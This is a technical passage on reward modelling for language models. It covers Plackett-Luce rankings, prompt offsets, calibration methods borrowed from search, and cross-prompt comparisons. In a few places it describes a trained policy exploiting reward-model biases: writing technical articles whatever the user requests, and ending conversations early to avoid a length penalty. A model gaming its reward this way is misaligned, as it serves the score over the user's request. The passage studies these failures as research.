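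How much information the pairs share is easiest to calculate when all the replies are equally good. A Plackett-Luce ranking of *K* replies then carries as much information about their gaps as

2 × (K − 1 − 1/2 − 1/3 − … − 1/K)

independent comparisons spread evenly over the pairs. Splitting the ranking wastes a little of this information, so the developer needs more rankings to reach the same precision.

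| Replies ranked | Pairs | Equivalent independent comparisons | Extra rankings needed after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 4% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 6% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 14% |

A ranking of nine replies is thus worth far more than one comparison, but only about a third of the 36 that splitting produces.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that OpenAI's reward model overfitted after a single pass over shuffled pairs. The overlap between pairs helps explain why, since after shuffling, each reply in a nine-reply ranking can contribute to eight separate updates. Keeping a prompt's pairs together improved accuracy on held-out comparisons and saved computation, because the model could score each reply once and reuse that score in all eight pairs.

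Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compare the two methods mathematically. They assume that rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that a score is a weighted sum of known features, with the same weights for every prompt. Both the full formula and the split pairs then recover the gaps with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rankings. With enough data, the full formula is more precise. In simulations with 10 to 500 rankings, it had the smaller error for lists of four and nine items, and its advantage was larger for nine.

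Zhu and colleagues measure error only on features that differ between replies to the same prompt. A feature that all siblings share, such as the length of the history, cancels out of every comparison, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee about its weight. Zhu and colleagues note that their results extend easily to lists whose items answer different prompts, so the mathematics can also handle comparisons across parents, if someone collects them.

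Splitting a ranking into pairs works even though the pairs overlap, because each pair taken alone still follows the Bradley-Terry formula. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) describes the resulting estimator as a moment estimator, meaning one that matches averages. If each reply has its own free score, the best fit makes each reply's expected number of wins equal its actual number. The model has to get these averages right, but the pairs don't have to be independent.

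*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) reports a result by Lee, Yi and Oh that longer rankings can improve efficiency under the Plackett-Luce model, which earlier analyses had failed to show. Yet the same researchers found that splitting the rankings can be faster and work better in practice. Both findings can hold because the full formula's advantage is modest for short lists and depends on people choosing as the model assumes. A small departure from the model could therefore outweigh that advantage.

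Splitting rankings into pairs becomes riskier when people give only part of a ranking. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) warns that weighting all the available pairs from partial rankings equally can give wrong scores even with unlimited data. Suppose rankers mark only the worst of B1, B2 and B3, and a developer records a win over it for each of the other two. B2 is worst in 24.5 per cent of rankings and B1 in 5.3 per cent, so the fitted gap between them is log(24.5/5.3), or about 1.5, while the correct gap is 1. If rankers mark only the best reply, the same procedure gives the correct gap.

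### What longer lists reveal

The most direct benefit of ranking several siblings is that someone who has read a long conversation once can order four replies to it instead of two. The ranking is also more detailed, since it can place B2 between B1 and B3, whereas a pair shows only that B1 beats B3. But people can't rank arbitrarily long lists reliably, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation of at most seven options.

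With three or more siblings, we can also test the model's assumption that a single score explains people's preferences. If people judge the pairs separately, their choices may form cycles. The merits in the example produce cycles 13 per cent of the time by chance, but a much higher rate would suggest that the assumption is wrong. A complete ranking from one person cannot reveal this, because it cannot contain cycles.

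Lists can also test the assumption that other replies don't affect how two replies compare. Suppose people are evenly split between a short answer and a detailed one, and a developer adds a near-copy of the detailed answer. Under Plackett-Luce, the short answer's chance of coming first falls from a half to a third. In reality it might stay close to a half, because the people who preferred the short answer would still prefer it. This matters for language models, which often produce several similar replies to the same prompt. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes RCPO, a method that allows other ranking models, including Mallows-type models. The basic Mallows model starts from one central order and makes a ranking less likely the more pairs it reverses from that order.

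### What merging rankings does to the gaps

When a dataset keeps only one merged order per group, as OpenAssistant's does, the fit keeps improving as the gaps between scores grow. For the order B1 > B2 > B3, the Plackett-Luce probability is 0.49 when neighbouring scores are 1 point apart, 0.76 at 2 points and 0.99 at 5 points.

Where people disagree, their original rankings can keep the reward gap between two replies from growing without limit. If two of three people prefer one reply to its sibling, their individual rankings give odds of 2 to 1, a reward gap of 0.69. If the rankings are merged into one, that gap grows without limit.

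Disagreement of this kind is common. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. If every comparison were equally hard, each labeler would have picked the more popular reply about 84 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.6. Merging removes this information from the training data. The theory of Zhu and colleagues avoids infinite gaps by assuming a limit on the size of the feature weights, but its bound on the error grows exponentially with that limit.

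Very large score gaps also make predictions fragile. If people prefer each of two replies to a third 99 per cent of the time, the two have equal scores and the model predicts an even split between them. If the first one's rate rises to 99.9 per cent, the model predicts that it beats the second 91 per cent of the time. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* reports a proof by Xu and Kankanhalli that Plackett-Luce is less sensitive to such changes than Bradley-Terry, although both become fragile when preferences are almost unanimous.

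### The same problem in web search

Search engineers worked on ranking several candidates before language models made the problem prominent. In learning-to-rank, they train a model to score the candidate documents for a query, and the search engine sorts the documents by score. The query corresponds to a conversation's history, and the documents correspond to sibling replies.

RankNet, a standard pairwise method, uses the same loss as a reward model. ListNet and ListMLE instead work on whole lists. ListMLE maximises the Plackett-Luce probability of the observed ranking. ListNet converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 and compares them with the documents' relevance labels:

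loss = −Σ labelᵢ · log(e^scoreᵢ / Σ e^scoreⱼ)

*Scale Calibration of Deep Ranking Models* (Yan, Qin and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding a constant to every score for a query changes neither RankNet's loss nor ListNet's. The constant also cancels in ListMLE's loss, as it does in Plackett-Luce. The scores can therefore order the documents for one query but can't be reliably compared between queries.

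Yan and colleagues also found that the scores can drift. The loss doesn't hold the average score at any particular level, so small updates to the network can keep pushing the average in one direction. The team trained models on Istella, a public search dataset whose documents have relevance labels from 0 to 4. A model trained with ListNet's loss ordered the documents well, but its scores had a mean squared error of 16.8 million, so they typically missed the labels by about 4,000 points.

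Such scores are useless where a later step needs them on an absolute scale. In search advertising, for example, the price of a click depends on the predicted probability that someone will click. Reusing the scores to train a second model causes a similar problem, so *Improving Neural Ranking via Lossless Knowledge Distillation* (2021) shifts and rescales them first.

### Remedies from search and advertising

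One remedy is to train the model on absolute labels and rankings together. In 2010, Sculley proposed Combined Regression and Ranking, which adds a loss for predicting each item's label to a loss for ordering the items. It often matched the best regression-only and ranking-only methods, and the ranking loss could improve label predictions for rare events such as ad clicks.

Yan and colleagues tested three versions of this idea. The first adds the two losses. The second gives the network two outputs, one for each loss, and uses only the calibrated output after training. The third adds the same imaginary document, with a fixed score of 0 and a fixed label, to every query's list. At the best fit, a real document's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its label to the imaginary document's label. Because every list includes the imaginary document, scores from different lists are on a common scale.

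The table gives their results on Istella. Ranking quality is NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant documents are nearer the top.

| Training method | Ranking quality | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.679 | 0.124 |
| ListNet's loss only | 0.698 | 16,800,000 |
| ListNet's loss, then one correction for all queries | 0.698 | 0.137 |
| Two losses added together | 0.684 | 0.278 |
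| Two outputs | 0.691 | 0.149 |
| Imaginary document | 0.699 | 0.135 |

The third row suggests that most of the error came from a shift or stretch that all queries shared, because a single correction could not have repaired large, erratic differences between them. Offsets can therefore be fairly consistent in practice even though the loss does not constrain them, but this correction used labels that sibling rankings lack. The InstructGPT team also applied one correction to its whole reward model, adding a constant so that human-written demonstrations scored zero on average. This leaves the differences between prompts unchanged.

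A correction after training doesn't stop the drift. Google's advertising system trains continuously, and after five months with ListNet's loss alone, the average predicted click rate was 99.6 per cent below the existing model's and ranking quality had fallen by 1.8 per cent. Adding a loss for the clicks themselves kept the average prediction correct and raised ranking quality by 0.9 per cent over the existing model. Google deployed this version.

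Adding the losses can also create a conflict. Suppose users click one document half the time and another a tenth of the time. The usual loss for predicting clicks is lowest when the two scores differ by 2.2, the difference in log-odds. ListNet's loss is lowest when they differ by 1.6, the log of the 5-to-1 ratio between the click rates. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (Bai, Jagerman and colleagues, 2022) removes the conflict by converting each score into a click probability and then computing each document's share of the list's total from those probabilities. Correct probabilities then minimise both losses. The method ranked documents best on all three public datasets tried. In a live test on YouTube search, it raised the click rate by 0.66 per cent and cut the share of searches that users abandoned by 0.31 per cent.

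These studies found different effects of calibration on ranking quality. On their public datasets, Yan and colleagues found that simply adding the losses made rankings slightly worse than using ListNet's loss alone, while Bai and colleagues found that it made them slightly better. In *Improving Pointwise Predictions with a Pairwise Ranker*, Hallman took another approach at eBay, combining an ordinary model's score with only the rank from a pairwise model, whose scores he calls "individually meaningless". This improved click rates without reducing advertising revenue.

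Search engineers can use these remedies because they have absolute labels, such as clicks or relevance grades. A sibling ranking has none, so even the imaginary document would help only if someone judged whether each reply was better or worse than it. Using a language model as the ranker also poses practical problems. *Explain then Rank* (2024) notes that text collections often contain fewer than 100 queries and that limited memory restricts how many documents a large model can process together.

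### Listwise training of language models

In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues at Google (2024) apply learning-to-rank losses directly to language models. They point out that training on order alone treats labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Their preferred method, LiPO-λ, weights each pair in the pairwise DPO loss. The weight grows with the difference between the two labels and with how much swapping the replies would affect the quality of the ranking. If the replies hold the same positions in both rankings, the top pair in the first list counts about 58 times as much as the top pair in the second.

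In the main experiments, a language model with 770 million parameters wrote eight replies per prompt, and a larger model judged every pair. Each reply's label was its average probability of winning against the replies in its list. The label therefore depends on how good the other replies are, so a reply labeled 0.9 in a weak list may be worse than one labeled 0.2 in a strong list. The table shows how often another model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

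| Training loss | Summaries | Anthropic dialogues | OpenAssistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on each label | 39.9% | 22.0% | Not tested |
| ListNet | 58.6% | 28.9% | Not tested |
| All pairs, equal weight (DPO) | 67.1% | 44.8% | 25.5% |
| Plackett-Luce | 67.1% | 43.3% | 23.5% |
| Weighted pairs (LiPO-λ) | 68.3% | 47.9% | 27.1% |

The full Plackett-Luce formula did no better than splitting the rankings into pairs, despite its theoretical advantage. LiPO-λ clearly led on the Anthropic dialogues, but its lead on summaries was within the margin of error. Human judges chose LiPO-λ's summary as the best of three 40 per cent of the time, against 19 per cent for DPO with equal weights and 16 per cent for Plackett-Luce.

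The OpenAssistant test is the closest to conversation-tree data because it used human rankings of three replies. But its validation set had only 155 prompts, and LiPO-λ's lead over DPO amounts to about two and a half of them, which is too few to show a difference between the methods.

Liu and colleagues also varied the length of the lists used for the summaries. Most methods improved with more than two replies per prompt, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists grew. Longer lists required many more judgements from the larger model, so this experiment doesn't show whether a fixed number of judgements would help more if used for longer lists or for more prompts.

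More recent methods keep the listwise approach but change other parts of the training. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* combines rankings with alternatives to the usual KL penalty. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) trains more cautiously when the recorded order may be wrong. This method preserved performance on clean rankings and made training more stable when the researchers systematically corrupted them. It also made larger sets of candidate replies more reliable when a reward model ranked new replies during training.

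## Whether scores can be compared across conversations

Algebraically, each sibling group's offset can take any value, but a real reward model is more constrained. One network scores every reply in every conversation, and before training on rankings it had already learned a great deal about good and bad answers as a language model. If its shared weights put replies from different conversations on roughly the same scale, the missing comparisons may do little harm.

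### What shared weights carry over

In the simplest shared model, a score is a weighted sum of features. Suppose one feature is whether a reply is well executed, and another is whether the user has already supplied the error message. Each merit in the example tree then equals 1 × execution + 3 × error message.

| Reply | Well executed | Error message in history | True merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
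| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The error message belongs to the history, so siblings always share the same value for it. With weights w₁ and w₂, the gap between B1 and B2 is

w₁ · (1 − 0) + w₂ · (1 − 1) = w₁

and the other two pairs give the same result. The rankings therefore set w₁ to 1 but provide no information about w₂.

Shared weights solve the problem for execution. A model trained only on rankings of A and B would still put B1 one point above B2, because the same weight applies everywhere. Shared weights don't solve it for the error message, because no pair ever changes w₂. If w₂ starts at 0, the model produces the fitted scores from the earlier table, which favour guessing. If pretraining happens to leave it at 3, the model reproduces the true merits. Rankings also don't train the weights for the conversation's topic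 or the user's mood, because these are the same for all siblings.

But a network might have a single feature for how close a reply brings the user to a working program, with values of 1, 0, 1, 0, 4 and 3. This feature differs by 1 in every pair, so training on the rankings gives it a weight of 1, and all six scores are correct. Both models fit the rankings equally well. A trained reward model could resemble either one, depending on the features it got from pretraining, so only measurements can show which.

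### How offsets behave in trained reward models

A prompt's average score can be partly predicted from the prompt alone, which would be impossible if offsets were arbitrary. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) had five language models write 32 replies to each of 4,000 prompts covering chat, instruction following, mathematics and programming. They trained a linear model to predict each prompt's average score from an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the prompt's text. For a reward model from OpenAssistant, the predictions explained 46 to 59 per cent of the variance in average scores on unseen prompts, depending on which language model wrote the replies. Within a single category, they explained 19 to 50 per cent.

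Offsets are therefore far from random, but a predictable offset can still be meaningless. For example, a reward model that added 5 points to every reply about cooking would have perfectly predictable offsets. Hasanaliyev and colleagues also used their predictions to send each prompt to the language model likely to score highest on it. This routing worked well, but it compares language models on the same prompt, so the offset cancels.

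They suggest two reasons for the pattern, but call both speculation. Training sets contain many prompts with only a few replies each, which may push the network towards a single scale. Some replies, such as refusals, may also get low scores whatever the prompt, which gives different prompts a common reference point.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much of the variance in scores lies between prompts rather than between replies to the same prompt. On NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, the share was 34 to 64 per cent for six reward models and about zero for human ratings of the same replies. On the older HelpSteer dataset, it was 45 to 65 per cent for eighteen models and 26 per cent for the human ratings. In the example tree, 89 per cent of the variance in true merit lies between sibling groups, but none of the variance in the fitted scores does.

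Most of the variation between prompts looks spurious partly because the human figures are probably too low. Only one person rated each HelpSteer reply, and random errors in those ratings count as variation within a prompt. Correcting for these errors raises the human share to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable the ratings are. HelpSteer2's annotators rated a prompt's two replies in sequence. The two ratings correlate at −0.08 in the training data, as they might if annotators partly graded each reply against the other. Grading this way would hide real differences between prompts.

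A more direct test is whether prompts whose replies get high average scores from the model also get high average ratings from people. The researchers averaged the model's scores over half of each prompt's replies and the human ratings over the other half, so that the same replies didn't influence both averages.

| Dataset | Model scores and human ratings | Human ratings on both halves |
|---|---|---|
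| HelpSteer | 0.22 to 0.31 | 0.38 |
| HelpSteer2 | Within 0.08 of zero | −0.10 |
| Reddit posts | 0.00 to 0.09 | 0.54 |

The reward models captured much of the difference in quality between prompts on HelpSteer but almost none of it on Reddit. Reddit's ratings are votes, though, which partly reflect how many people saw a post. On HelpSteer2, the ratings did not differ consistently between prompts, so the models had no difference to capture.

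When the researchers replaced every HelpSteer prompt with the same generic instruction, the correlation between the models' average scores and the average ratings, both taken over all of a prompt's replies, fell from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. The useful part of the offset therefore depends on the models having the prompt as input. But scores still clustered strongly by the original prompt after it was removed. Replies to the same prompt resemble one another, so a preference for some feature of the replies can raise or lower the scores of a whole sibling group.

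Some of the variation in scores across conversations is clearly error. When the researchers split HelpSteer2's single-turn prompts at the median length, all seventeen models they tested gave lower average scores to replies to the longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings did not clearly differ between the two halves.

### Selecting replies from a pool

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed the Poolwise protocol to test whether this information helps with a decision. The protocol takes replies to many prompts, keeps a fixed fraction with the highest scores, and measures their average quality using independent labels. It separately measures how often the model orders siblings correctly. In the HelpSteer test described earlier, subtracting each prompt's average score lowered the average quality of the selected replies for all six models.

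| Reward model | Trained on | Loss of helpfulness (0 to 4 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | Pairs | 0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1) | Pairs | 0.26 |
| Tulu 3 | Pairs | 0.15 |
| URM | Ratings | 0.15 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 0.13 |
| DPA | Ratings | 0.07 |

The models trained on pairs lost at least as much as those trained on ratings. Training on pairs never rewarded the models for getting a prompt's average score right, yet those averages improved the selection. WildReward, a model trained to make scores comparable across prompts, lost 0.17 points.

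A prompt's average score combines its offset with the real quality of its replies. Subtracting the average would therefore hurt even a perfect reward model if some prompts attracted better replies than others. If the offsets had been mostly noise, however, removing them should have improved the selection. On HelpSteer, the useful information outweighed the noise. When the averages were subtracted, 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 selected replies came from the third of prompts with the best-rated replies.

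The offsets were still far from ideal. The researchers calculated that the original selection would improve by 0.36 to 0.48 points if it kept the model's order within each prompt but took the best possible number of replies from each. Correcting the order within prompts as well would add only 0.04 to 0.06. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the ideal selection also exploits random errors in the ratings, but they suggest that comparing replies across prompts was a much bigger weakness than ordering siblings.

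Two other tests gave similar results. On news summaries, subtracting the averages reduced the selected summaries' coverage of key facts by up to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, for five of six models. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, the share of selected replies that complied fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. All six candidate replies complied for 218 of these prompts, and none did for 54, so a model could do well just by recognising easy prompts.

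Selecting replies to easy prompts raises the average quality of a training set but also changes which tasks it covers, which may not suit the developer's purpose. Such selection also has not been shown to improve the finished assistant.

### Training with and without prompt averages

The Poolwise researchers also tested what happens when a reward model learns the averages directly. If a model learns to predict ratings, its squared error for a prompt splits into two parts:

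error = error in the differences between siblings + (average score − average rating)²

They trained one model on both parts and another on the first part only. For a third model, they replaced each prompt's average rating with one from another prompt. All three used the same 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four replies each. They repeated the training with five random seeds at each of two model sizes. They then tested the models on 1,123 other prompts, again keeping the top 30 per cent of replies. The table gives the results for the larger size, 1.7 billion parameters.

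| Average ratings in training | Sibling pairs ordered correctly | Helpfulness of selected replies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| From another prompt | 74.7% | 3.23 |
| None | 76.1% | 3.23 |
| Random selection | Not applicable | 2.85 |

The model trained without averages was the best at ordering siblings, but it selected worse replies than the model trained with the correct averages. The smaller models showed the same pattern, and training with the correct averages did better with every seed. A developer who chose a reward model by its accuracy on sibling pairs would have picked the wrong one for this task.

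A second experiment used pairs from HelpSteer2. A model trained only on the difference between two siblings' ratings lost 0.16 points when the researchers subtracted prompt averages from its scores. The model trained on the correct averages lost 0.14, and the one trained on averages from other prompts lost 0.07. This is the clearest evidence for the shared-network objection, because the first model's offsets improved the selection even though it learned only from differences.

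Bradley-Terry training on the same pairs did worse. The selected replies were 0.18 points less helpful than with the correct averages. Five models trained with different random seeds also varied widely. Differences between prompts accounted for 56 to 81 per cent of the variance in their HelpSteer scores, compared with 43 to 48 per cent for models trained on full ratings.

The extra variation didn't seem to reflect quality. If offsets carry useful information, a reply's score should rise with its sibling's rating, even after accounting for the reply's own rating. It did in the six released reward models, but the effect was close to zero in the five Bradley-Terry models. The released models are larger and were trained on different data, so the experiment doesn't show why their offsets were more useful.

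*Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports a broader version of this problem. Reward models that perform alike on familiar data can give very different rewards when developers use them to train a policy. Combining reward models from different pretraining runs generalised better than combining models that differed only in their later training. This fits the idea that pretraining helps determine the parts of the reward that the preference data don't.

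The Poolwise experiments have several limits. The main test of released models used only 378 prompts, and two of the models had documented exposure to some of the test data. The size of the loss depended on which language models wrote the replies used to calculate the averages. Retraining with identical settings changed the order of 15 to 19 per cent of sibling pairs. The researchers lost the weights of some models after scoring them, so they trained replacements for part of the analysis.

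### When an offset attaches to a format

Chatbot developers have also treated offsets as a bias to remove. In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) observe that a reward model reads the prompt and the reply as one sequence, which makes it hard to learn an offset that depends only on the prompt. If all the training replies to a prompt share some feature, such as a format, the model can tie the offset to that feature instead of to the prompt.

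Suppose the training data contain requests for technical articles, answered only with technical articles, and requests for advertisements, answered only with advertisements. Rankings never compare the two formats, so the reward model may score every technical article 3 points too high without affecting the loss. But during reinforcement learning, the policy may respond to a request for an advertisement with a technical article. If this reply gets the extra 3 points and its sibling doesn't, the offset changes the difference between their scores. The policy then learns to write technical articles whatever the user requests.

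The team built a dataset of about 50,000 prompt-reply pairs in 20 formats and found such errors. For example, when the prompt was for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, the ordinary reward model scored a technical article higher (−3.01) than an advertisement (−3.15).

Their remedy adds a second output to the reward model, which predicts the average score from the end of the prompt. They also add a loss term that keeps each reply's score close to this prediction, and they subtract the prediction from the score before reinforcement learning. With this method, the advertisement scored −4.19 and the article −5.76. The new loss term must have caused this reversal by changing what the model learned about the replies themselves, because the subtraction shifts the scores of all replies to a prompt by the same amount.

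Results against ordinary RLHF were mixed. The method raised a reading-comprehension score from 29.5 to 31.6 and left a general-knowledge score unchanged, but the average score on MT-Bench, which uses two-turn conversations, fell from 3.09 to 2.98. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat pairs fell from 90 to 74 per cent, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their added constraints reduce its accuracy. A more elaborate version that also corrects for reply length raised the MT-Bench score to 3.67, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the offset.

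### Preferences that ignore the prompt

Shared weights can also lead a model to apply a preference in contexts where it doesn't belong. A model that learns to score detailed replies higher may still do so when a user asks for a short one. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) divide the score into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the reply, and a prompt-related part, which depends on both the prompt and the reply.

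To separate the part of a score gap that depends on the prompt from the part that doesn't, the researchers calculate the gap between two replies' scores under various prompts, giving more weight to prompts that could plausibly have produced both replies. The prompt-free gap is the number that, when subtracted from every gap, makes the model's average preference between the replies exactly even. For example, if the gap is 3 under one prompt and 1 under another, and both prompts count equally, the prompt-free gap is 2. The remaining +1 and −1 depend on the prompt.

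When Mao and colleagues replaced the correct prompts with random ones, a strong reward model's score gaps stayed centred on their original values, even for pairs from its training data, so much of its preference depended on the replies alone. They then trained new reward models mainly on pairs with small prompt-free gaps and postponed the others. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72 to 82 per cent for a model based on Llama 3 and from 66 to 75 per cent for one based on Mistral. They caution that real rewards may not split neatly into a sum of two parts.

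This method doesn't measure offsets, because they cancel out of every gap, but the prompt-free part can change gaps. This difference helps reconcile the method's result with the Poolwise measurements, in which replies' scores fell by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations when the replies were paired with random wrong prompts. When neither reply answers the prompt, a reward model can lower both scores and still rank the same reply higher.

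### Why the same offset can help or harm

A prompt's average score is useful for selecting data if it predicts how good the replies are, and removing it loses that information. In single-turn reinforcement learning, an offset that is the same for every reply to a prompt adds noise but has no effect on average, while an offset that also depends on the reply can teach the policy a bad habit. Poolwise and the work on prompt-template bias can therefore both be right.

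Training over a whole conversation requires keeping the deserved differences between groups' scores while removing bias. In the example tree, the group containing B1 and B2 deserves its high scores because the request for the error message made those replies possible. Subtracting each group's average would remove the benefit of that request from the scores. But keeping the raw offsets would also keep any bias related to the topic, the user's mood or the length of the history. The assistant's earlier replies can influence the last two, so a policy could learn to exploit those biases.

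None of these studies compared the scores of replies from different turns of one dialogue. Hasanaliyev and colleagues cut their multi-turn conversations down to the first message. The HelpSteer prompts used in the main Poolwise test have one turn. The MT-Bench results include second turns, but they measure the finished assistant, not whether a reward model scores the two turns consistently.

The closest evidence comes from 163 multi-turn prompts in HelpSteer2, where Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored only the final replies. For all seventeen models, differences between conversation histories accounted for a larger share of the variance in scores (40 to 82 per cent) than differences between single-turn prompts did (22 to 55 per cent). When they removed everything before the last user message, scores changed by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations. Some of this change is appropriate,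 since a good reply may depend on something the user mentioned earlier.

The bias against longer prompts also looked stronger when the researchers included multi-turn conversations. Replies to the longer half of all HelpSteer2 prompts, which are largely multi-turn, scored 0.21 to 0.73 standard deviations lower, while human ratings again did not clearly differ. If the same bias applies as a single dialogue grows, later replies will lose points for coming later, and a policy trained on the sum of the scores may learn to end conversations early.

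Branches of the same tree might be easier to compare than unrelated conversations, because they share an opening prompt and usually a topic, so some of their offsets may cancel. But they differ in what the user has revealed, whether earlier advice worked and how the user feels about it. A reward model could treat a frustrated message as evidence that the previous reply failed, or it could score every reply to a frustrated user lower. Researchers cannot tell which from sibling rankings alone. They would need to have people rate replies at several turns of the same dialogues on a common scale, then check whether the model's average scores rise and fall with those ratings. Without such a test, good results on separate prompts are weak grounds for adding up a reward model's scores over a conversation.

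## Ways to put replies from different conversations on one scale

A developer who needs comparable scores can collect evidence about the offsets instead of relying on those that shared weights happen to produce. The developer can ask people to compare replies to different messages or rate replies one at a time, or can use users' reactions as labels. Statistical adjustments take less work, but they set the offsets by a rule and add no evidence about how good a group's replies are.

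### Comparing replies to different messages

The Bradley-Terry formula works for any two replies, even if they answer different messages. If rankers compared B2 (merit 3) with A1 (merit 1), 88 per cent would prefer B2. The fitted scores from the earlier table predict only 27 per cent, so this comparison would expose an error that no sibling pair can. One more comparison, between A or B and a reply from either later group, would connect all six replies. Comparing whole conversations also links branches, although rankers then judge the sum of the replies instead of each one.

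Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, see no theoretical reason to compare only replies to the same prompt. They first consider a neural network that is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss to score a joint embedding of prompt and reply. They prove that, as the number of comparisons grows, the network's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones, and the gaps between its scores approach the true reward gaps. They summarise this as convergence to the real reward up to an additive constant.

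The theorem assumes that the true reward changes smoothly with the embedding, that preferences are rarely near-unanimous, and that training comes close to the best possible fit. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its bound on the error shrinks in proportion to

n^(−k / (k + d))

where *n* is the number of comparisons and *d* is the number of values in the embedding. The number *k* is larger for smoother rewards and for preferences that are less often near-unanimous. With *k* = 4 and *d* = 2,000, doubling the data lowers this bound by only 0.14 per cent. The theorem therefore supports the method in principle but gives no useful estimate of how much data a real reward model needs.

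It also doesn't cover gaps between prompts if the two replies in every training pair share a prompt. It bounds the average error over pairs drawn in the same way as the training pairs, which in that case are all siblings. The fitted scores in the example tree are perfect by that measure, even though they place B2 three points too low relative to A1. Requiring a smooth reward doesn't help, because a prompt's offset can vary smoothly with the part of the embedding that describes the prompt. "Up to an additive constant" means one constant for all replies only if the comparisons connect the prompts; otherwise, each prompt can have its own constant.

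#### Accuracy and information

Sun and colleagues also argue that annotators label cross-prompt pairs more accurately. They assume that an annotator picks the better of two replies with probability

σ(skill × difference in merit)

and that the merits of replies to one prompt follow a normal distribution. In their base case, skill times the standard deviation of the merits is 1, and they report that annotators label 67.5 per cent of sibling pairs correctly. Their formula actually gives 72.5 per cent for this case; the lower figure corresponds to half the variance.

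Two random replies tend to differ more in quality when they answer different prompts, because average reply quality also varies between prompts. If those averages vary as much as the replies to a single prompt do, the share of correct comparisons in the base case rises from 72.5 to 77.8 per cent. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of distributions, switching to cross-prompt pairs never lowers the average accuracy.

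The proof requires accuracy to depend only on the difference in merit. If people find it harder to compare a poem with a tax calculation than to compare two poems, their skill is lower for cross-prompt pairs. In the case just described, a 29 per cent drop in skill would cancel the gain.

An accurate label can also be uninformative. In *Reviving The Classics* (2025), Shen, Sun and Ton point out that a chess match between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player. They measure what a pair contributes with Fisher information, which describes how precisely data determine a model's weights. If a score is a weighted sum of features, a pair's information about one weight, with the others known, is

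(difference in that feature)² × p × (1 − p)

where *p* is the probability that the first reply wins. For siblings, the first factor is zero for every feature of the history. In the example, comparing B2 with either A1 or A2 does provide information about the weight for having the error message. But B2 beats A2 95 per cent of the time and A1 88 per cent of the time, so the comparison with A1 is about 2.3 times as informative, even though annotators get it wrong more often.

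#### Experiments with a simulated annotator

To test cross-prompt pairs, Sun and colleagues had six language models write two replies to each prompt from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. An existing reward model labelled 40,000 pairs in place of annotators, with random errors added. Some new reward models were trained on sibling pairs and others on randomly matched replies to different prompts. Each new model then picked the best of 500 replies to every test prompt, and the existing reward model scored its choices. The models trained on cross-prompt pairs made clearly better choices.

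Cross-prompt pairs helped most when siblings were close in score. In one version, the researchers generated ten replies per prompt and kept the two in the middle of the ranking. Reward models trained on these sibling pairs often failed to improve on the original language model, while cross-prompt pairs worked much better. In another version, they kept the best and worst of the ten, and cross-prompt pairs offered little benefit but did no obvious harm. Two randomly drawn siblings were about as close in score as the middle-ranked ones, which suggests that ordinary datasets have the same problem.

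The experiment shows that cross-prompt pairs help a reward model order siblings. However, picking the best of 500 replies to one prompt doesn't depend on the offsets, so the experiment doesn't test whether scores for different prompts are on one scale. Selecting replies from a pool that covers many prompts would test that directly.

The bigger weakness is that the experiment uses a reward model to simulate the annotator. A reward model gives every reply a number, so it can compare replies to different prompts as easily as siblings. People might find those comparisons harder, and the experiment doesn't test this. If the annotating model learned from sibling rankings, its cross-prompt labels would also pass on its own offsets, whether or not they are meaningful. *Reviving The Classics* found that cross-prompt pairs made labelling more efficient in most cases, but it also used a reward model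 as the annotator and measured success only among replies to the same prompt.

#### Whether people can judge such pairs

Neither study asked people to compare replies to different prompts. The closest human evidence comes from InterMT, whose annotators compared rounds from different dialogues. InterMT shows that people can do this under close supervision, but not how well volunteers would agree with one another.

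The rankings would depend heavily on how the question is worded. If rankers are asked which reply helps the user more, B2 should beat A1. If they are asked which reply makes better use of what the assistant knew, A1 might win, because the user hadn't yet provided the error message. The second question has rankers judge each reply against what was possible at that point, which removes the difference between the groups that the comparison was meant to measure.

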